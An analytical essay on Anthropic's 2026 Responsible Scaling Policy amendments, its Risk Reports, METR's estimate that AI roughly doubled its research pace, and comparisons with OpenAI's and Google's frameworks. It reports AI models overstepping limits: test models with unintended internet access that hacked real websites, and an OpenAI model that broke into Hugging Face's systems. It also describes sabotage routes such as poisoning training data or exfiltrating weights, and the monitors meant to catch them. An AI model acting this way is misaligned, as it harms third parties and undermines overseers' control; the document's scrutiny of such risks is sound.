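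The Frontier Safety Roadmap also changes separately from the policy, as Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows, so the policy can differ from the company's current plans. Version 3.4 still lists systematic alignment assessments among Anthropic's plans, although the company retired the corresponding Roadmap goal in October. Anthropic may well continue the assessments, but someone who read only the policy would not know that the company had retired the goal.

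### Four amendments in 134 days

Anthropic took 29 months to go from version 1.0 to version 3.0, with three versions in between. It then published four more versions in less than five months.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2 April 2026) redefined the research threshold and stated that the company may pause even when Appendix A does not require it. On its website, Anthropic described these updates as minor and said they did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the changelog it wrote that the new threshold involved "some substantive changes".

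The statement about pausing doesn't give Anthropic any new power or duty. The company was already free to pause, and in November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Version 3.1 also loosened two rules on Risk Reports. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to comment on each draft, but Anthropic now only has to ask for comprehensive internal feedback. The second change affects models that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic now compares their risks with those of the models in earlier Risk Reports instead of its public models. If Anthropic kept a powerful model to itself for a year, version 3.0 would have required every report to cover it, but under version 3.1 one report might be enough. Reports must still cover models that do large-scale, fully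 autonomous research, regardless of this comparison. The changelog does not list the second change, but readers can find it in Anthropic's marked-up comparison with the previous version.

**Version 3.2 (29 April 2026)** gave the Trust more power. Anthropic must now conduct an external review of all or part of a Risk Report whenever the Trust requests it, even if the report does not cover a highly capable model or contain significant redactions. The Trust must also approve the reviewers, whereas Anthropic previously only had to consult it about them, and Anthropic must brief the Trust regularly. These are improvements, but the review can be private, and Anthropic does not have to delay a release until the reviewer has finished.

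In version 3.3 (26 May 2026), Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help a group such as a moderately resourced team with expert support. A model now crosses it if it can replace scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top programmes. It compares the model's effect with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

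Version 3.3 lowered the threshold by including weapons whose effects would be comparable to those of COVID-19. Version 3.0 covered only weapons that could do far more damage, so a model that could replace the specialist for a COVID-scale weapon would cross the new threshold but not the old one. The new threshold is higher in another respect. A model that made a team of experts much faster but could not do the specialist's part could cross only the old threshold.

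Anthropic also changed when it must analyse a new model between Risk Reports. It now compares the model with every model whose risks it has analysed publicly, including in system cards, rather than only those in the latest Risk Report. This avoids repeating much the same analysis for similar models. For a model used only internally, the current text requires an analysis only if the model could pose much greater risks from sabotage or automated research. A greater ability to help make biological weapons no longer triggers an analysis for these models. Customers cannot misuse them without access, but someone could still steal them.

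**Version 3.4 (8 July 2026).** Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) revised the research threshold again and made four changes to Risk Reports:

- Anthropic must give the full, unredacted report to at least 200 employees, and no longer to all regular-clearance staff. It explains that some information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. But the minimum of 200 does not rise as the company grows.
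- A report may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication. A report published on 31 August could therefore leave out a model released on 15 August, though Anthropic would still owe a separate analysis if the model were significantly more capable than earlier ones.
- Anthropic must disclose each redaction in the public version. It says its previous report already did this.
- Different outside reviewers may read different parts of a report, provided that at least one of them reads each part. This allows Anthropic to use specialists, but possibly nobody outside the company will assess the whole argument.

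Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 has a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report, including both revised thresholds.

### How the research threshold moved

The threshold for automated research has had four wordings since May 2025.

| Version | What has to happen | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The world's most capable model gains two years' worth of effective compute in one year, or Anthropic projects that it will | Average growth from 2018 to 2024, about 35-fold a year |
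| 3.0 | A model could compress two years of AI progress into one | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.1 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research, and could accelerate further | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI |
| 3.4 | As in version 3.1, but further acceleration must seem likely | The same expected rate, and also the fastest sustained rate observed without significant help from AI |

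"Competitive cost" means within a factor of five. Replacing the whole research staff is a new way to cross the threshold, and it does not require measuring the pace of progress.

Anthropic added an example in version 3.1, and kept it in version 3.4, to explain what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which squares the normal growth to give 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

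Until version 3.1, the baseline was a historical average, which outsiders could check. Since then, it has depended on what Anthropic thinks would have happened without AI's help. Nobody can observe that scenario, and it becomes harder to estimate as AI does more of the research.

Version 3.4 adds an observed rate, which has to hold over at least three generations of models. If *e* is the yearly growth Anthropic would expect without AI's help and *f* is the fastest sustained growth it has observed without such help, the requirements are:

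- version 3.1: growth of at least *e*²
- version 3.4: growth of at least *e*² or *f*², whichever is larger

On this measure, the threshold in version 3.4 is always at least as hard to cross as the one in version 3.1, and it can be much harder. Suppose the best sustained growth without AI's help was ninefold a year, but growth would since have slowed to threefold because chips had become scarce. If AI tools bring it back up to ninefold, one year now brings as much progress as two years would have without them. That would satisfy the comparison in version 3.1, but version 3.4 would require double the earlier best pace, which is 81-fold growth a year.

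Anthropic made this change deliberately because it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which then speeds up development further. If AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue at its old pace.

This is a good reason for changing a threshold meant only to detect runaway progress. But the threshold also determines when Anthropic recommends protection against states and malicious insiders, and those dangers depend more on what the AI can do than on how fast overall progress is. In the example, a rival that stole the model could gain the same large boost to its research, even though overall progress had not accelerated. Anthropic could have kept the old definition for security and used the new one for runaway progress.

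Changes to this definition matter especially because the threshold determines which models count as highly capable, and therefore when Appendix A can require a delay and when some external reviews become mandatory. The people revising the definition know roughly how close their models are to the threshold, and the company benefits if it moves further away. But some flaws in a definition only become apparent when people try to apply it. Anthropic says this one "has proven difficult to operationalize", which is believable because the company struggled with the simpler question of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher.

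Anthropic stated four months after the change that it had met the threshold, so the change did not make the threshold impossible to meet. Under version 3.1, Anthropic might have had to conclude this sooner. Whenever it changes a threshold, Anthropic could remove this doubt by publishing whether its current models would have crossed the old one.

### Do the amendments tighten or loosen the policy?

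| Version | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | States that Anthropic may pause in other cases | Clarifies |
| 3.1 | Adds replacement of research staff to the research threshold and changes its baseline | Mixed |
| 3.1 | Drops separate internal reviewers | Loosens slightly |
| 3.1 | Compares internal models with those in earlier Risk Reports | Loosens |
| 3.2 | Lets the Trust request reviews and approve reviewers | Tightens |
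| 3.3 | Rewrites the novel weapons threshold | Mixed |
| 3.3 | Requires fewer analyses between Risk Reports | Loosens slightly |
| 3.4 | Adds a second baseline to the research threshold | Loosens |
| 3.4 | Limits who must receive unredacted reports | Loosens |
| 3.4 | Lets reports stop up to 30 days before publication | Loosens slightly |
| 3.4 | Requires disclosure of redactions | Tightens |
| 3.4 | Lets outside reviewers divide up a report | Loosens slightly |

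More of the changes loosen the policy than tighten it, but several are small and were made for sensible practical reasons. The most important loosening is probably the second baseline for the research threshold, since so many other duties depend on it. The most important tightening is the Trust's new power over reviews, which lets people outside Anthropic's management demand scrutiny that executives might prefer to avoid. None of the amendments restores the required pause.

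### What is a revisable commitment worth?

Karnofsky's answer was that revising the policy took a year of hard work and that the old rules put real pressure on staff. That answer looks weaker after the later amendments. Anthropic rewrote the novel weapons threshold three months after version 3.0 took effect, and the research threshold twice in under five months. A full rewrite may take a year, but Anthropic can change when a duty applies by editing a few sentences.

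His point about pressure is stronger than his point about difficulty, but staff will feel less pressure from a threshold if they expect the company to revise it before reaching it.

Anthropic could keep corrections easy and still require the Trust's approval for any amendment that makes a threshold harder to cross. The Trust must already approve the choice of outside reviewers.

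## How has version 3 worked in practice?

Between February and December 2026, Anthropic published two full Risk Reports, restricted access to a model because of a danger the policy no longer covers, and said it had met its threshold for automated research. None of its announcements show that version 3 has forced it to delay anything. The policy did not require the company's most burdensome safety decisions in this period.

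### The first Risk Report

Anthropic published its first Risk Report on 24 February, the day version 3.0 took effect. The most capable model it covered was Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic rated every risk low or very low. METR's critical review of the section on automated research followed on 8 May. METR accepted the rating but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR published one review of the report it originally received and another that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. Outside criticism therefore improved the report, but only about ten weeks after its publication.

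METR found no specific redactions to comment on, but the section relied heavily on evidence that readers could not see, including internal test suites and Anthropic's own monitoring for signs of acceleration. This exposes a weakness in the rules on external review. They apply when Anthropic removes important information from the public version, so they don't cover evidence that it leaves out of both the public and unredacted versions.

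### Why did Anthropic hold back Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected organisations that defend software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026), Anthropic said it limited access because of how well the model could find and exploit serious software flaws.

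Anthropic chose to hold the model back, at some commercial cost, though the RSP did not require it to. Version 3.1, which had taken effect five days earlier, had no threshold for cyber operations, and Anthropic rated the model's risk as low or very low for the threats the policy does cover. Version 2.2 would not have required the restriction either, although Anthropic would have had to consider limiting access to a model with such abilities.

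The wider release came on 9 June. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the general version, Claude Fable 5, would pass questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic released a version of the same model with fewer safeguards under the name Mythos 5.

This is good evidence that Anthropic will act on a danger even when no rule requires it. It also makes the gap in the policy harder to defend, because the danger that most affected a release in 2026 was one Anthropic had dropped from the RSP six weeks earlier. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough to count, but thinks the policy needs to deal with them in practice.

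Some readers also questioned whether Anthropic had reported on the model in time. Anthropic had made an early version available to its own staff on 24 February, the day it published the Risk Report, so the report's account of its most capable model was already out of date. The forum user joanv asked whether the report should have mentioned the new model. Version 3.0 probably did not require this, because it covered an internal model only once Anthropic had determined that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, and Anthropic may not have done so on the first day.

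A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, accuses Anthropic of missing a deadline. The policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of the model's risks when it deployed the model publicly, and Anthropic included one in the system card of 7 April. Under that rule, the discussion was late only if partners had the model earlier and their access counted as public deployment. For internal models, the policy set a separate deadline of 30 days after Anthropic determined that a model was in scope. The card came out 42 days after internal use began, so Anthropic met that deadline only if it made the determination on or after 8 March. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did without knowing the date of the determination.

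### The August Risk Report

The second report appeared on 14 August, ten days before the six-month limit. It is 186 pages long and describes the situation on 15 July, the earliest date that version 3.4 allowed.

| | February report | April update on Mythos Preview | August report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable model covered | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Model 2", used only inside Anthropic |
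| Risk of sabotage by AI | Very low | Very low, but higher than before | Low |
| Risk from automated research | Very low, as METR summarised it | Threshold not crossed | Low |
| Risk from non-novel weapons | Very low | Very low, but not negligible | Low |
| Risk from novel weapons | Low | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low |
| Automated-research threshold | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
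| Published outside reviews | METR on automated research | – | METR on sabotage and on automated research |

For the April update, Anthropic planned to show some external reviewers the redacted passages and ask whether the redactions were appropriate. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an external review, but Mowshowitz notes that the Trust did not use it in August.

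Version 3's reporting rules clearly gave the public more information about Model 2, which Anthropic called somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and did not intend to release. The public had not known about the model, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) led with it. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. Under version 2.2, Anthropic published summaries only for models it deployed, so outsiders might never have heard of Model 2.

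The higher risk rating for non-novel weapons resulted from a gap in Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic disclosed that the gap had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to a blog post on the report's security aspects, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The classifiers are central to the firmest promise in version 3, which is to keep the ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they were. If the gap had closed by the time of the report, it must have opened by mid-September 2025, so at least five months of it fell under version 2.2 and its stricter-looking standard. Neither version's procedures caught the gap quickly, but version 3 required Anthropic to tell the public about notable lapses, which it did in this case.

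Anthropic's argument about sabotage depends heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving noticeable signs. If that is right, finding no signs of serious sabotage is good evidence that little is happening. Anthropic adds that a model would probably have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, and that its monitoring would probably catch at least one attempt. It assessed eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of later models or copying its own weights to outside computers.

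Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice. In one evaluation, its models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and three incidents involved hacking real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, begun after trouble at OpenAI. The objection is strong because the problem went unnoticed without the models hiding anything; the records existed, but nobody had looked at them in the right way. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if its claim about covert capabilities were false, and it raised its overall rating from "very low" to "low" to allow for such uncertainty.

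Mowshowitz nonetheless thought better of Risk Reports than he had in February. Anthropic had disclosed several embarrassing episodes, including a production run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour, and agents that had access to sensitive resources and ran without monitoring or restrictions. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but not that the company would choose to reveal them all.

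METR reviewed the sabotage section in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Version 3.4 would not allow such a veto in a mandatory review, because it lets reviewers publish anything except confidential information. The October review was useful, but it did not test the independent process the policy describes.

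### METR measures the acceleration

METR then had much better access. Between 12 August and 29 October, a small METR team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees, worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its models for free for the work.

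METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast new models' scores rose before and after October 2025.

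| METR's estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

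Anthropic put the speedup at about 1.7 in a recent system card, and including newer internal models raised it to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress, a reading that no longer holds once the internal models are included.

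Faster progress would not count towards the threshold if it came only from more chips or more staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it by about 80 percent, slightly less than a doubling. That can be enough under version 3.4, because AI only has to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling.

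METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. But it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Research also involves choosing which problems to work on, and such tests show less about that.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. The redacted material includes forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a sensible concern when the subject is how to build AI faster. METR was allowed to state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, and it warned that much of the hidden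 evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore cannot check most of the case themselves and have to trust METR's judgement, which is still better than having only Anthropic's.

### Did the August report understate the acceleration?

On the same day, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a separate review of what Anthropic had told the public in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, contrary to what Anthropic had said.

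METR had seen both the public and private versions of the report, which differed in emphasis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

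METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR is right, because the threshold is 2 and the most important fact was how close the figure was to it. A reader of "less than two" could easily have imagined 1.3 or 1.5.

The public wording was not false. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic was at fault for giving the public its best guess without the doubt it had recorded in private.

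The review also shows why outside access matters more than a report's length. Someone who read all 186 public pages could not have found the 1.97 figure. The policy did not require METR's review, because Anthropic had not concluded that any model in the report was highly capable. An understatement of how close the company was to that threshold could therefore have gone without outside review, which becomes mandatory only once the threshold is reached.

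Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, drew a stronger conclusion from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold and argues that AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two.

The policy's own example helps explain Cotra's reasoning. In it, doubling the pace turns a ninefold yearly gain into an 81-fold one. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold, which is three normal years of progress in one (3 × 3 × 3). Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so their labour is only part of what produces better algorithms. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. If so, research three times as fast needs about nine times (3²) as much effective labour. She raises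 the figure to about ten because new ideas become harder to find.

Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain, and a different assumption about experiments would change it a lot. It roughly matches informal reports from Anthropic staff, who estimated their own speedup at about 12-fold, though people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

### The statement of 10 November

Anthropic's view changed quickly in the documents for its share sale. The first version of its prospectus, filed on 26 October, warned investors that Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". On 2 November, Anthropic added that this had happened in the past and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold.

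Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Version 3.4 of the RSP was then in force, and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. It allows Anthropic to base a finding on a forecast. Under its test for the pace of progress, Anthropic considers the threshold met where "we observe or expect double the rate of progress", provided that automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration seems likely. This is sensible, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is done. But it makes the finding very hard to check, since Anthropic has not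 published which models it expects, when it expects them, or how much it expects progress to speed up.

The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff. This assessment and the next day's statement can both be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research, but together they make the policy harder to apply.

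### What the finding triggers

Mandatory external review and the duties to delay apply only to models that Anthropic concludes are "highly capable". A finding about expected models and the general pace of progress does not clearly identify any such model, so Anthropic could say that it has met the threshold and still hold that none of its current models qualifies.

The next Risk Report, due by 14 February 2027, will test how external review works in practice. If the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic redacts as much as it did from METR's assessment, it would almost certainly count as significantly redacted, and Anthropic would have to arrange a full external review. If Anthropic decides that no model in the report is highly capable, only the Trust can require one. The policy's table of company plans mentions external review at the highly capable threshold without any condition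 about redactions, but the table itself creates no commitments.

Anthropic said in the filing that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and that further reports would follow. The policy had not required METR's reviews of the August report either, so Anthropic may well go beyond the minimum again.

The rule for when Anthropic is in the lead covers models it already has and models it "will imminently develop", so a finding about future models could satisfy the first condition if those models are close enough. The other condition is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and Anthropic's own statements are evidence against that. Amodei has said that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless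 it uses AI to improve AI. A company that believes this can hardly claim a safe lead, so the rule very probably does not require a delay.

On 30 November, 20 days after the finding, Anthropic announced a voluntary delay in training. It slowed down alone, though only for a few weeks. Mowshowitz had concluded from the first prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

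The finding also brings forward the company's own plans for this threshold, which were only partly complete. Anthropic had met its jailbreak goal, and its security projects had produced more than prototypes. Anthropic says it now signs all internal model output to detect tampering, and that this has caught one rare, harmless fault. It also said it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. But it no longer had a dated goal for alignment, and its central records of AI development were not due until January.

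The missing records are probably the most serious gap. Anthropic warned investors in the same filing that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as AI does more of its work, and the records are its main plan for preventing that. Version 3.4 treats an unfinished safeguard at this threshold as something to report, while version 2.2 would have treated it as a reason to stop.

### The same point under version 2.2

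Version 2.2 would probably have affected Anthropic earlier, because it required the company to show that its models were sufficiently below a threshold. That would have been hard in August, when Anthropic privately considered it plausible that the acceleration had passed a factor of 2.

The old threshold was not quite the same, however. AI R&D-5 required roughly thousandfold growth in effective compute within a year, and Anthropic measured this on the world's most capable model, whoever built it. Its baseline of 35-fold growth a year gives a rough idea of how METR's figures would have translated:

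| Acceleration | Equivalent yearly growth |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 35^1.4, or about 150-fold |
| 1.9 times (METR's main estimate for Anthropic) | 35^1.9, or about 860-fold |
| 1.97 times (one indicator in the private August report) | 35^1.97, or about 1,100-fold |

These are only illustrations, because METR used a different measure and a later baseline. They show that Anthropic might have argued that the world as a whole was well short of the threshold. But its own models were close enough to it, and the estimates uncertain enough, that Anthropic would have had difficulty ruling out AI R&D-5.

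If Anthropic could not rule it out, the two policies lead to very different results.

| Question | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What if Anthropic is unsure? | It must act as though it has crossed the threshold | It reports the doubt |
| What security does it need? | At least ASL-4 | At least its existing ASL-3 protections; roughly RAND SL4 is recommended |
| Can it keep training and using such models without stronger security? | No, on the most reasonable reading | Yes, if the two executives think the benefits justify the risks |
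| Do competitors matter? | A careless rival could let Anthropic lower its safeguards | A clear lead, or rivals that are all safe, could require a delay |
| Must it explain itself? | It would be expected to write an affirmative case about dangerous goals | It must assess the risk in its next Risk Report |

Under version 2.2, Anthropic could have avoided the policy's requirements by, for example, invoking the escape clause or amending the policy, but doing so would have been conspicuous in the weeks before the company sold shares to the public.

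Karnofsky predicted that this kind of pressure would push Anthropic to find its models below the threshold, and the November statement gives his view some support. With no automatic pause at stake, the company said openly that it had met the threshold, based on a forecast that nobody outside could have used to prove it wrong. Legal liability could also explain the statement, because companies are liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, while the RSP carries no such penalty. Anthropic used softer words in the Risk Report, then made its plainest statement in the prospectus three months later.

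## What have other developers and governments done?

The published frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain no equivalent to Anthropic's Risk Reports, and there is little sign that either company used version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken its own commitments. OpenAI still had a written rule about halting development, and in August 2026 it paused part of its work on a model that might have triggered that rule. California and the EU require developers to write and follow safety frameworks, but Anthropic meets those requirements mainly through a document separate from the RSP.

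### A hope and a worry

Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so Williams and Freund expected version 3.0 to influence what those companies did next. They hoped other developers would adopt Risk Reports and roadmaps, but worried that some would lower their own commitments, especially on pausing, without becoming more open in return.

The hope has mostly not come true. Google published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026, less than eight weeks after Anthropic's rewrite. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a GovAI staff member, lists Anthropic-style Risk Reports among the things the framework still lacks. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, but it is meant to explain how the company meets new laws. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

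OpenAI has moved closer to Anthropic on outside scrutiny. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic gave METR similar access voluntarily; the RSP, including version 3, did not require it.

Google's revision mostly made its framework stricter. It added earlier thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for models that could do significant but not yet severe harm. One covers models that are stealthy and situationally aware enough that Google cannot rule out their undermining human control. Google also raised the security it recommends for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

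OpenAI's direction is less clear. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework on 18 August because the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI described the new approach as broader, but it could also use the rewrite to drop a rule it finds burdensome. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

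These are only two of the 11 companies with similar frameworks, so smaller developers may have reacted differently.

### Three frameworks compared

| Subject | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company halt development? | Only in certain competitive situations | Yes, at the Critical level, until it has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit rule |
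| What if a competitor lacks safeguards? | No duty to delay | It may lower its own, under three conditions | It may count this as a reason to accept weaker protections |
| What does it publish about risk? | A Risk Report every three to six months | Test results and reasoning for major releases | No regular report on overall risk |
| Changes since February 2026 | Four amendments | Rewrite announced on 18 August | Earlier thresholds and stronger security |

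OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In each area, a model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards for a High model before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Like Anthropic's old rule for AI R&D-5, this rule sets a threshold before anyone has written the protections that would allow work to resume.

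For automated research, OpenAI's rule would take effect much later than Anthropic's old one. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. METR measured a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic, which is about enough to reach Anthropic's own threshold but far too little to meet OpenAI's speed test.

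Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires the company to judge the remaining risk acceptable before it releases a dangerous model to outsiders. If the danger comes from automated AI research, the company must also do this before using the model internally for high-risk purposes. Neither judgement is a condition for continuing to develop the model. Google does consider security when it decides whether further development is acceptable, but it can approve less than the recommended level if its security matches what others apply to similar models.

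Google recommends roughly RAND SL4 security for a model that can do all the work of any AI research team at about the same cost. It writes that the whole field must adopt SL4 together, which is close to Anthropic's present position. The GovAI post does not list this idea among the April changes, so Google probably did not take it from version 3.0. If Google and a rival both had such a model but only SL3 security, Google could decide that SL3 is adequate because its rival has nothing better. A rival with the same policy could give the same reason, and neither company would have to improve.

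OpenAI's clause about competitors is more demanding. The company may lower its safeguards only if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must also conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Two rivals could not both meet that last condition, so they could not both use the clause to justify matching each other's weaknesses.

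Anthropic's old escape clause had no such floor, and it could apply when a rival was only about to reach a threshold. Anthropic could have modeled its new policy on the stricter exception. That would not have solved the problem of knowing what rivals are doing, but it would have made the company that wanted to proceed responsible for finding out.

Anthropic is clearly ahead on publication. OpenAI promises to release its test results, its reasons for deploying a model and, for the more dangerous models, information about safeguards. It ties this to major releases, so it might not publish anything about a powerful model that it only uses internally. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also writes a report on each covered model and considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. These are closer to Risk Reports, but they cover individual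 models, and OpenAI does not promise a regular public account of the company's overall risk. Google only aims to share information with governments if a model at one of its critical levels poses a material risk to public safety that Google has not addressed.

### OpenAI's partial halt

OpenAI's halt rule had its first real test on 7 August 2026, when the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability for an upcoming model, Astra. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework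 required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

OpenAI had already become more cautious because, during testing, another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do.

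OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. New classifiers now check the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

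OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Constantin overstates this by calling it "a fifth of the machine", because the estimate does not cover the company's other computing. Anthropic's promise to adopt competitors' better protections could oblige it to try to match this system.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development for safety, and that its framework had committed it to a pause at the Critical level. That is broadly correct, but some training and testing of Astra continued under the stricter controls. That was consistent with the framework if those controls amounted to the missing Critical standard, or if the commitment to pause did not yet apply because OpenAI had only failed to rule out the Critical level.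 The two-week pause also covered other models, and OpenAI said the reason was a general need to keep safeguards ahead of capabilities.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level. Two days later, the company released it as GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The release came 27 days after the first announcement.

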